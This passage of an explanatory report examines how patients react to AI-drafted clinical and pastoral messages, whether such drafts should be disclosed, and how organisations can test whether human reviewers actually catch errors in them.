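Clarke had a similar experience with her own therapist, who sent her an email that was longer and more polished than usual. At first Clarke was pleased, because the length made her feel that the therapist had taken time over every point in her own sensitive message. Then she noticed an unfamiliar font and American-style dashes. The therapist said that she dictated her longer emails to AI. This may well have been true, and if so the ideas were the therapist's own, but Clarke still suspected that the therapist had pasted her whole private email into ChatGPT. The therapist could not have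 settled that worry by reviewing the reply, because it was about what she had done with Clarke's email.

The third client, Declan, accidentally saw his therapist's screen during a video session. The therapist was typing what Declan said into ChatGPT and picking from its answers. He was choosing what to use, as a reviewer does, although this was a live conversation rather than a drafted message. That did not reassure Declan, who confronted him at their next meeting. The therapist cried and said he had run out of ideas.

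### What patients ask for

The incidents involve people who were already upset, but researchers have also asked larger groups of patients what they would accept, and most consider review important. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* reports on interviews with 40 patients at an academic medical centre, published in 2026. Nearly all insisted that a clinician review an AI draft before it goes out. They mostly saw portal messages as a way to get something done, such as getting a refill or an answer, rather than to deepen a relationship. Many saw their clinicians as busy and thought drafts helped both clinicians and patients.

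Many of them expected more care and reassurance in messages about uncertainty, anxiety or worrying test results, and some wanted the clinician to write the message or talk to them in person. Most also wanted to know when AI had drafted a message, though they had no clear preference about the wording or timing of the notice. They therefore wanted both review and disclosure, whereas California's AB 3030 lets a hospital omit the notice if a provider has reviewed the message.

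Focus groups in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also wanted a clear distinction between AI-generated messages and notes that clinicians write. One participant asked how a shared algorithm could account for people's different diets and lifestyles. A doctor who adapts each draft to the patient would address that worry, but the patient needs a way to know that the doctor has done so.

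Another 2026 survey asked 1,185 patients to choose between a fast reply from AI and a slower one from a clinician. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* reports that 57.4% preferred the fast AI reply for logistical matters such as appointments and refills, but 63.1% would wait for a professional to answer medical questions.

The answers about mental health bear more directly on counselling. Of the patients, 63.9% wanted to hear directly from a therapist, 50.2% were comfortable with AI messages that a therapist had reviewed, and 44.3% were comfortable chatting with AI alone. These groups overlap, so some people who would rather hear from a therapist would still accept a reviewed draft. The share of patients who were comfortable was only about six percentage points higher with a therapist's review than without it, which suggests that most people who dislike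 AI in this setting still dislike it when a therapist checks the words. The comparison is imperfect because chatting with AI differs from reading a message.

### The same words under different labels

Experiments can show people an actual message, rather than asking them to imagine a policy as surveys do, and change only what they believe about its author. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, run in late 2023 with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. The members read replies to three invented messages, about a medication refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which doctors checked and changed very little. Each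 reply had a label naming a human author, a label naming AI, or no label, and some labels were deliberately false.

| Replies grouped by | Readers satisfied with the reply |
|---|---|
| AI wrote the text | 85.0% |
| A doctor wrote the text | 75.6% |
| Label named a human | 82.0% |
| No label | 81.0% |
| Label named AI | 78.0% |

On a five-point scale, readers rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher for the AI's text than for the doctors', and their sense of being cared for 0.43 points higher. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which may explain much of this. Labelling a reply as AI rather than human lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had written the text, so it is reasonable to subtract this from the 0.30 and estimate that a correctly labelled AI draft would score about 0.17 points higher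 on satisfaction than a correctly labelled doctor's reply.

Anand Chowdhury, one of the researchers, told Healio in *‘Reassuring’ findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) that disclosing the use of AI would not alienate patients. But the survey's readers had volunteered to advise the hospital, none was waiting for news of a real scan, and the doctors they read about were not their own. The survey also never compared a label that mentioned a doctor's review with one that did not, so it can't show whether review made the AI-drafted messages more welcome.

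Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested this directly. In two experiments with a total of 2,280 people, everyone read the same advice to patients about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group believed that a doctor had written it, another that an AI had, and a third that it came from both. In the second experiment, the researchers described the third source as "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor".

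Readers found the advice more reliable and more empathetic when they thought a doctor had written it alone. The difference in the first experiment was small, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Readers rated advice labelled as reviewed no higher than advice labelled as AI-written on either measure. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they believed AI had played any part. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

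A doctor had edited ChatGPT's text in every case, so only the label that mentioned both was true. Advice with that label was received no better than advice credited to AI alone. This need not conflict with the interviews, in which nearly every patient insisted on review, because people can demand a safety check without feeling any warmer towards the text that passes it.

The wording of the label may also have mattered, because it presented the chatbot as the author and the doctor as its editor. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted a human and an AI together more when they were assured that humans would make the final decision. Patients could therefore respond better to a notice that a doctor decided what to tell them than to a notice that a doctor corrected the AI.

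### Feeling heard

In these experiments people judged medical advice, which can be useful whoever wrote it. Sympathy might depend more on its source. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote about a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that sometimes misstated which. The AI's replies made them feel more heard and better understood, but replies from either source were rated lower when labelled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people felt equally heard by the AI and the person when the labels were accurate, because the two effects cancelled out.

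In another experiment that Wenger and colleagues summarise, AI wrote every reply, but some were labelled as human-written. The more readers suspected that AI had edited a "human" reply, the less empathetic they found it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Clarke's doubts about her therapist's email. The link could run either way, since readers who find a reply cold may suspect AI for that reason.

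Wenger and colleagues then ran four studies in which people chose a human or an AI to give them sympathy and received a reply from whichever they chose. In one scenario, participants imagined going to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. People chose the human more often, but when they chose the AI, they rated its reply higher than the human replies and judged that more effort had gone into it. The pattern held when people described their own experiences.

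The result about effort is odd, because these readers knew a machine had written the text. They seem to have judged effort from the text itself, as Clarke did when a long email persuaded her that her therapist had thought about every point. Length and detail used to be fairly good signs that someone had put effort into a letter. A model produces both in seconds, so a recipient who relies on them may credit the sender with work the sender didn't do.

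In the first of these studies, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. A later one used carefully selected replies, some by trained crisis responders. None of the experiments tested a message from someone the recipient already knew, which is the usual case in pastoral care. A reader can judge a stranger's reply only on its words, whereas Ruth would compare a letter from Claire with Claire's two visits to Danny in five months and with what she said at the graveside.

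### Is a reviewed message the sender's own?

People who see no need for disclosure can argue that a message belongs to whoever approves it. A manager who signs a letter her secretary drafted agrees with what it says and will answer for it, and nobody expects her to name the secretary. On this view, a doctor who has properly checked an AI draft is in the same position, and a notice about AI could mislead the patient by suggesting that nobody had thought about her case. The experiments give this argument some support, because if a label makes identical words less comforting, leaving it off may be kinder to the patient.

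But the comparison with a secretary depends on people knowing that a letter from a large office may not have been written by the person who signed it. The Duke readers reacted to unlabelled replies much as they did to replies labelled as human, and Cavalier and colleagues think this may be because people assume a human author unless told otherwise. As long as they do, not disclosing the AI's role leaves them with a false belief about who drafted the message. Chowdhury expects that assumption to change as patients get used to AI, and if it does, the secretary argument will become stronger.

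The comparison also assumes that the manager told the secretary what to say. A doctor who dictates her conclusions and has a model tidy them up is in a similar position to the manager, but one who starts from the model's choice of topics has also delegated part of the decision about what to say. The Boston oncologists' replies took on the content of the drafts even though the doctors approved every word.

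Those who favour disclosure can argue that the act of writing a personal message is part of what the recipient receives. A woman who reads three paragraphs about her dead brother believes that someone sat and thought about him. If the sender only approved the text, that belief is false, even if every sentence is accurate. Hope's and Clarke's reactions fit this argument closely. The experiments fit it only partly, because people who knew that an AI had written to them still felt heard to some extent, which suggests that words can console even when no one has put effort into writing them.

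Reis and colleagues call the lower ratings for AI an anti-AI bias. That seems fair for the reliability ratings, because advice about acid reflux is equally sound whoever wrote it, and a patient who ignores it because of its label could be worse off. The term is less fair for the empathy ratings. "I am so sorry" is a claim about the person who says it, so a reader who learns that a machine produced it has good reason to doubt it. The doubt would be mistaken if the doctor read the sentence, felt it and kept it for that reason, but the patient can't learn this from the label "AI" alone.

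Cavalier and colleagues favour disclosure. They argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that clinicians already hold more power than patients and should not add to it by hiding things. They don't think the small loss of satisfaction justifies silence. They also mention letting each patient choose whether to be told about AI, which they consider ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice.

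Readers in a follow-up survey ranked five disclosure notices. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was also the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke is adopting it. The notice is accurate when a doctor thoroughly reworks a draft, but it would overstate the doctor's role in the AI replies in Duke's survey, which GPT-3.5 wrote and doctors barely altered. Patients may like the notice because they take it to mean that their doctor wrote the message. If so, when the doctor has only skimmed the draft, the notice misleads them about what they care about most.

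### Routine and intimate messages

The case for reviewed AI drafts is strong when the message is about a refill or an appointment. Patients mostly want a quick, correct answer, and more than half would accept one from AI alone. They don't read such messages as signs of affection, so the sender gets no undeserved credit for effort. Disclosure has little downside here, and a short standing notice would satisfy most patients' wish to know.

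The limits of what counts as a routine message are harder to define. In the Duke survey, an AI label lowered satisfaction by about as much for a message about a refill as for one about a possible cancer, which seems to contradict patients who say they want AI kept to minor matters. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients in 2023 had not yet formed distinct views about different uses, or that the survey was too small to detect a difference. Another possible explanation is that the survey varied how serious a message was but not how intimate. A reply about a scan is serious, but the patient mainly needs information from it. Hope's message about her dog was medically trivial and contained no question, so her therapist could usefully send only sympathy.

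Review and disclosure may not be enough to make an AI-drafted intimate message acceptable to the person who receives it. A reviewer can remove an invented memory or a stray line from the chatbot, but the recipient may still mind that the sender did not come up with the words. Vanderbilt's students were offended even though their message included an honest notice that AI had been used. If Claire had corrected every fault in her draft to Ruth and added that she wrote it with the support of automated tools, Ruth could still reasonably have wondered why her pastor needed help to say that she was sorry about Danny.

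Some pastors and counsellors find such messages so hard to write that they may send nothing without an AI draft. The recipient is probably better off with the draft than with silence, and the experiments suggest that she may take real comfort from it. But the sender can often say what makes the message hard to write. Hope's therapist could have written that she had never had a dog and would like to hear about Hope's. That message would have taken two sentences, needed no notice about AI use, and told Hope the truth about what her therapist did and did not understand.

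## How can review be made to work, and how can an organisation tell whether it does?

Telling reviewers to be careful seems to achieve little. Training in AI did not stop doctors from being misled by bad advice, and warnings did not reliably make writers edit more. The more promising remedies change what the reviewer has to do. Researchers have tested most of them on tasks other than personal messages, so an organisation that adopts one needs to check whether its own reviewers now catch more errors.

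### Decide what to say before reading the draft

Claire saw the draft before she listed what Ruth needed from a reply. It would have been safer to write the list before asking for a draft. Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function: it interrupts a quick, habitual judgement and makes the person think. Medical checklists are another example.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people in the United States. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. In some rounds, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer.

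The table shows how people did at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong:

| | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| With a forcing step | 48% | 27% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a simple delay. Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, people were no more accurate with a forcing step than without one, and they found the system more complex when it included one. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more on average, so a step like this may be least helpful to the reviewers who need it most.

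The closest test on correspondence was of a reply tool for phones. Gmail, Outlook and similar apps hide the incoming email while the user asks for an AI reply and reads it (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025, *Content-Driven Local Response*). Someone answering Ruth this way would have to check the draft against their memory of her message. With the tool tested in the paper, the user taps a sentence in the incoming email and types a response to it or picks a suggested one. The AI can then turn these responses into a full reply. In a study of 126 people, the tool reduced typing and led to more varied replies than one that drafted the whole message.

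The user chooses which sentences to tap, so a pastor could still skip Ruth's last sentence. People can also use the tool without much thought. In an earlier trial, 17 people composed 30% of their replies entirely from suggestions and made no edits. The researchers did not test the tool on sensitive messages.

Having reviewers write their own answer before they see the AI's may protect facts better than tone. The dermatology doctors, who first answered alone, mostly kept their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The people in Röttger's experiment also wrote first, but they still approved AI versions that changed how they came across.

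### Ask the reviewer a question about the draft

A forcing step can also come after the draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people in Britain and the United States review AI output for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft based on it, and three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. Another had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked a button.

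People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most. But neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked the button. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group looks less accurate than the button group. That analysis also reverses which tasks people did well on, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, the second analysis would favour the question about assumptions. As published, the experiment doesn't settle whether either question is better than none.

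It does suggest that organisations shouldn't choose a question by its popularity, since participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. For a pastoral draft, a question about assumptions might be "What does this reply take for granted about Ruth?" That could help Claire notice that the draft assumes Ruth is in ordinary grief and secure in her faith. Nobody seems to have tested such a question on personal messages.

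### Let the AI comment on the sender's own reply

The AI Christian Partnership recommends that churches use AI mainly to critique or refine work. The best test of this approach on supportive messages is a trial of HAILEY, an AI tool that suggests ways to make a reply more empathetic. For *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022), Sharma, Lin and colleagues recruited 300 users of TalkLife, an online platform where people support one another with mental health problems. After brief training in empathy, each participant replied to ten real posts. A randomly chosen 139 could use HAILEY, which suggested sentences to insert or to replace what they had written, such as "It must be a real struggle!" in place of "Don't worry!"

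Other TalkLife users compared the replies. They rated those written with HAILEY more empathetic 47% of the time, those written without it 37% of the time, and the two equal in the rest. A program that scores empathy from 0 to 6 gave averages of 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without. Scientific American reported a 20% increase in recipients' ratings, apparently from this study. That figure comes from the program's scores and amounts to about 0.3 points on the six-point scale. The people who had posted the original messages did not rate the replies, which the supporters wrote outside the platform.

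The difference was larger among supporters who said they found the replies hard to write. They averaged 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without it. This is encouraging for a pastor or counsellor who struggles to find words, though the researchers made this comparison only after the trial.

Supporters who wrote first did not always send their own words. In the researchers' breakdown of how people used the suggestions, 65% mostly inserted them with a click, while 18% took the idea and put it in their own words. Some participants also complained that the suggestions assumed they had been through the same trouble as the person they were answering. A supporter who accepted such a suggestion would claim an experience she had never had, much like the made-up memory of church suppers in Claire's draft. The researchers excluded posts about suicide and self-harm, so the trial can't show how well HAILEY would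 work for a message like Ruth's.

The way the AI gives its comments also seems to matter. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared comments attached to particular passages with help in a chat window. Writers who got attached comments pasted in fewer words and felt more strongly that the text was theirs, and the quality of their revisions was about the same. The main drawback of either tool is that the sender still has to write the first version.

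### Make the draft easier to check

Explaining the AI's answer does not reliably help people spot its mistakes. In the meal experiment, the explanation included a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Whenever the AI was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed the omission. Yet in these cases, people who were shown the list from the start found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence without examining its content.

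An explanation is more likely to help if it makes the draft quicker to check. Claire's draft says the hospice will collect the bed. A paragraph justifying this would give her more to read, but a link to the hospice's page on returning equipment would let her check it in seconds. She would still have to read the page, because the dermatology doctors mostly deferred to wrong answers when a source seemed to support them.

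Software could also highlight any statement that has no basis in the incoming message or the sender's notes. In Claire's draft, it would mark Danny's warm smile at the church suppers and the promise to visit. A warning signal improved doctors' scores when an AI's diagnoses contained planted errors, but highlighting seems to be untested on personal messages. Reviewers might assume that unmarked sentences are safe, but the software can't mark a sentence that is missing and could easily fail to mark a doubtful one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that current language models can't reliably express how uncertain they are.

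The model could also leave blanks that only the sender can fill. It might write "I keep thinking about [something you remember about Danny]", and the software would not send the letter until Claire replaced the words in brackets. This would make the model less likely to invent a memory and would make Claire think about Danny before she sent anything. But she could just type "his kindness", and the draft would have blanks only where someone had expected the letter to need a personal detail. This too seems untested on personal messages.

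### Draft fewer messages

Some messages should not begin from an AI draft, and an organisation can make this a rule. TechTarget reports that the researchers who interviewed 40 patients advise hospitals to decide in which clinical situations staff should use AI drafts, while allowing for patients' preferences. They also want the records software to stop clinicians from sending unreviewed drafts, though it can't make clinicians read them.

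Automatic sorting is a weak way to enforce such a rule. The HAILEY researchers filtered out posts about self-harm by searching for specific words and phrases, but one post got through because its writer had put spaces between the letters of "cut". Ruth's message contains no such phrase, so even a filter that recognised altered spellings would miss it.

Another remedy is to limit the number of drafts. This seems to be untested on personal messages, but simple arithmetic supports it. A 150-word draft takes about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about 230 words a minute. If a doctor spends another 50 seconds on the patient's message and chart, forty drafts take an hour, not counting edits. She can't review them all properly in twenty minutes. Reviewers may also tire early, since the TalkLife supporters' replies became less empathetic over a session of about half an hour. With a limit,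 some patients would wait longer unless the clinic hired more staff.

### What edit rates hide

The edit rate, the share of a draft's words that the reviewer changes, is one of the easiest measures to collect. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used AI to draft notes from recorded visits. They produced 7,545 notes in two months of 2024, but the vendor could supply edit rates for only 960 individual notes. The median edit rate was 9%, and the physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

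The physician at 69.3% was not necessarily more careful than the one at 1.9%, because the software may have suited some kinds of work better than others. The median edit rate was 34% for ear, nose and throat notes and 8% for family practice, although the first figure comes from only 21 notes.

The physicians also rated 356 draft notes for errors and had no concerns about 68% of them. Yet they edited about 85% of the notes for which the vendor supplied edit rates. The samples were different, but the gap suggests that many edits had nothing to do with errors. A dangerous error may take only a few words to fix. One draft included an incorrect instruction for a patient to continue her current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The physician gave this error the highest severity rating, though correcting it might have changed only 1% of the note.

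Sorting edits by type is more informative. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Changes to tests, procedures or orders appeared in 40% of the passages, and changes to empathy, rapport or politeness in 3.1%. These proportions are reasonable for clinic notes but would be worrying in letters to bereaved people. The work took eight coders, so a small organisation would have to settle for sorting a sample of its edits. The coders also agreed only moderately with one another.

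Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking over time how many notes physicians edit heavily and how many they leave unedited. If the share of unedited messages suddenly rises, a manager should read some of them before blaming anyone, because the vendor may have improved the model.

### Reading time and rejection rate

Time on screen can reveal when a reviewer approved a draft too quickly to have read it, but a longer time doesn't prove that they read it. A reviewer who approves a 150-word draft after ten seconds has had time to read about forty words. If the draft stays open for five minutes, the reviewer may have read it carefully or may have been on the phone.

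A minimum reading time wouldn't solve this, because a reviewer can look at something else until it runs out. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment came before people saw the AI's suggestion, when they could still form their own view. A minimum reading time starts after the draft has appeared, so it doesn't give reviewers that chance.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend also tracking what people do to verify an answer, such as opening its sources. A hospital could record whether the doctor opened the patient's chart before approving the message. Opening the chart is better evidence of checking than a long pause, though a doctor can open a chart without reading it.

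The rejection rate, the share of drafts that reviewers discard, depends heavily on how good the drafts are. The invented figures below are for 100 drafts:

| | Faulty drafts | Faulty drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful doctor, old software | 30 | 24 | 7 | 31% |
| Same doctor, better software | 10 | 8 | 9 | 17% |
| Doctor who rejects at random, old software | 30 | 9 | 22 | 31% |

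The careful doctor catches 80% of the faulty drafts with either program, but her rejection rate falls by almost half when the software improves. The doctor who rejects drafts at random has the same rejection rate as she had with the old software, but he lets through 21 faulty drafts, compared with her six. A high acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it doesn't distinguish someone who relied on the AI from someone who had already reached the same view.

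They also recommend measuring outcomes, such as whether people achieved what they wanted. A clinic could count how many patients write back to ask the same question. This would work less well for a church, since few mourners complain.

### Plant errors and count how many reviewers catch

Airports have long measured directly what their baggage screeners catch. In a technique called threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who notices it should press a button, and the system then reveals that it was a test. The system also alerts screeners when they miss one. Supervisors learn how often each screener catches these images. The tests may also help screeners stay alert, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

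The same method is riskier with messages. The airport's bomb exists only on the screen, so missing it harms nobody. A seeded error is in the draft itself, and if the reviewer misses it, the recipient will get it unless something prevents the draft from going out. The safest test therefore takes place away from the real inbox:

1. Someone who won't take the test invents the incoming messages, to protect people's privacy, and keeps the answers.
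2. That person puts plausible errors in some drafts, including omissions, and leaves others sound. Ghosh and colleagues used errors that an AI might really make, and kept two of their five tasks free of them.
3. Reviewers work in a training copy of the software that cannot send anything.
4. An error counts as caught only if it is gone from the version the reviewer would have sent.
5. Reviewers see what they missed.

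A test in the live inbox would be more realistic because reviewers wouldn't know which drafts were part of it. A hospital could use copies of messages that a colleague has already answered, provided the software blocks the test replies and alerts the reviewer to the test before they phone the patient. Staff should know in advance that tests will happen. If managers punish people for missing errors, staff have a reason to warn one another about the test messages, which makes the results useless.

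Suppose that five counsellors each review eight drafts, of which four are faulty. They catch 14 of the 20 errors, or 70%. The true rate could be quite different, because 20 is a small number. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is 0.7, n is 20 and z is 1.96, which gives an interval of about 48% to 85%. The counsellors may catch anywhere from about half to about six in seven of such errors. If they had caught 70 of 100, the interval would be 60% to 78%. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow if one careless counsellor accounts for most of the misses, because the formula assumes the results are independent.

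The total can also hide differences between types of error. If the counsellors caught nine of ten wrong facts but only five of ten omissions, they should probably spend more time rereading the incoming message. Their changes to the 20 sound drafts matter too, because a reviewer who rewrites everything could remove every error without noticing any of them.

Half of the drafts in this test were faulty, far more than in ordinary work, so 70% may overstate how well the counsellors would normally perform. Planting an error in one draft out of fifty would be more realistic, but collecting 20 results would then take 1,000 drafts.

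### Do mandatory checks become a ceremony?

People can learn to complete any compulsory step without thinking. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record their own estimate before seeing the AI's, then verify the AI's evidence and document their conclusion. They concede that mandatory verification can "become ceremonial", and they have not tested whether their procedure improves accountants' judgement. A counsellor who must type her key points before seeing each AI draft might soon enter "acknowledge feelings, offer support" for every client.

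They also warn that a person's own first mistake can become an anchor. If Claire had listed the quiet house, the boots and the bed but overlooked Ruth's last sentence, a draft that covered all three would have looked complete, and her list would have made her more confident in a dangerous reply.

These are good reasons to avoid steps that staff can complete with the same answer every time, such as ticking a box marked "I have reviewed this message". A better step might ask the counsellor to copy out the sentence in the client's message that worries her most. She can still do this badly, but a supervisor who reads ten of her answers beside the clients' messages will probably notice. The organisation could also require the step only for messages where a mistake would matter, so that staff don't go through it forty times a day.

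The organisation can also test whether the step works by giving seeded drafts to two similar groups of reviewers and requiring only one group to complete the step. If both groups catch about the same share of errors, the step is probably wasting time. A small test won't settle this, because each group would need to review about 120 faulty drafts for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 70% to 85%. A hospital could manage that, but small counselling practices would have to pool their results.

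### What can a pastor do alone?

A pastor who uses five drafts a week has no software logs and nobody to test her. If someone planted an error in one of every fifty drafts, she would receive about five a year, so collecting 20 results would take four years.

She could still exchange tests with a pastor from another church. Each would invent a few messages, generate replies with a chatbot, add errors to some of the replies and send the set to the other. Ten drafts twice a year wouldn't give them a reliable measure of how many errors they catch, but they might learn that one misses wrong names and the other doesn't notice when a reply fails to ask a question it should have. Asking a chatbot to plant the errors would be quicker, but it would probably plant only the kinds it can identify as errors.

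She could also review a few of her own sent messages once a month. For each one, she could reread what the person wrote, list what they needed and only then look at her reply. She would be judging her own work, but after a month she may find it easier to see what the draft left out. If she finds a question she never answered, she can still contact the person.

She can note her main points on paper before opening the chatbot, or write the reply herself and ask for comments with the private details removed. More simply, she could write all five letters herself, an option a busy clinic may not have. If a draft saves her ten minutes a letter, this would take an extra fifty minutes a week, and she would have no drafts to check.
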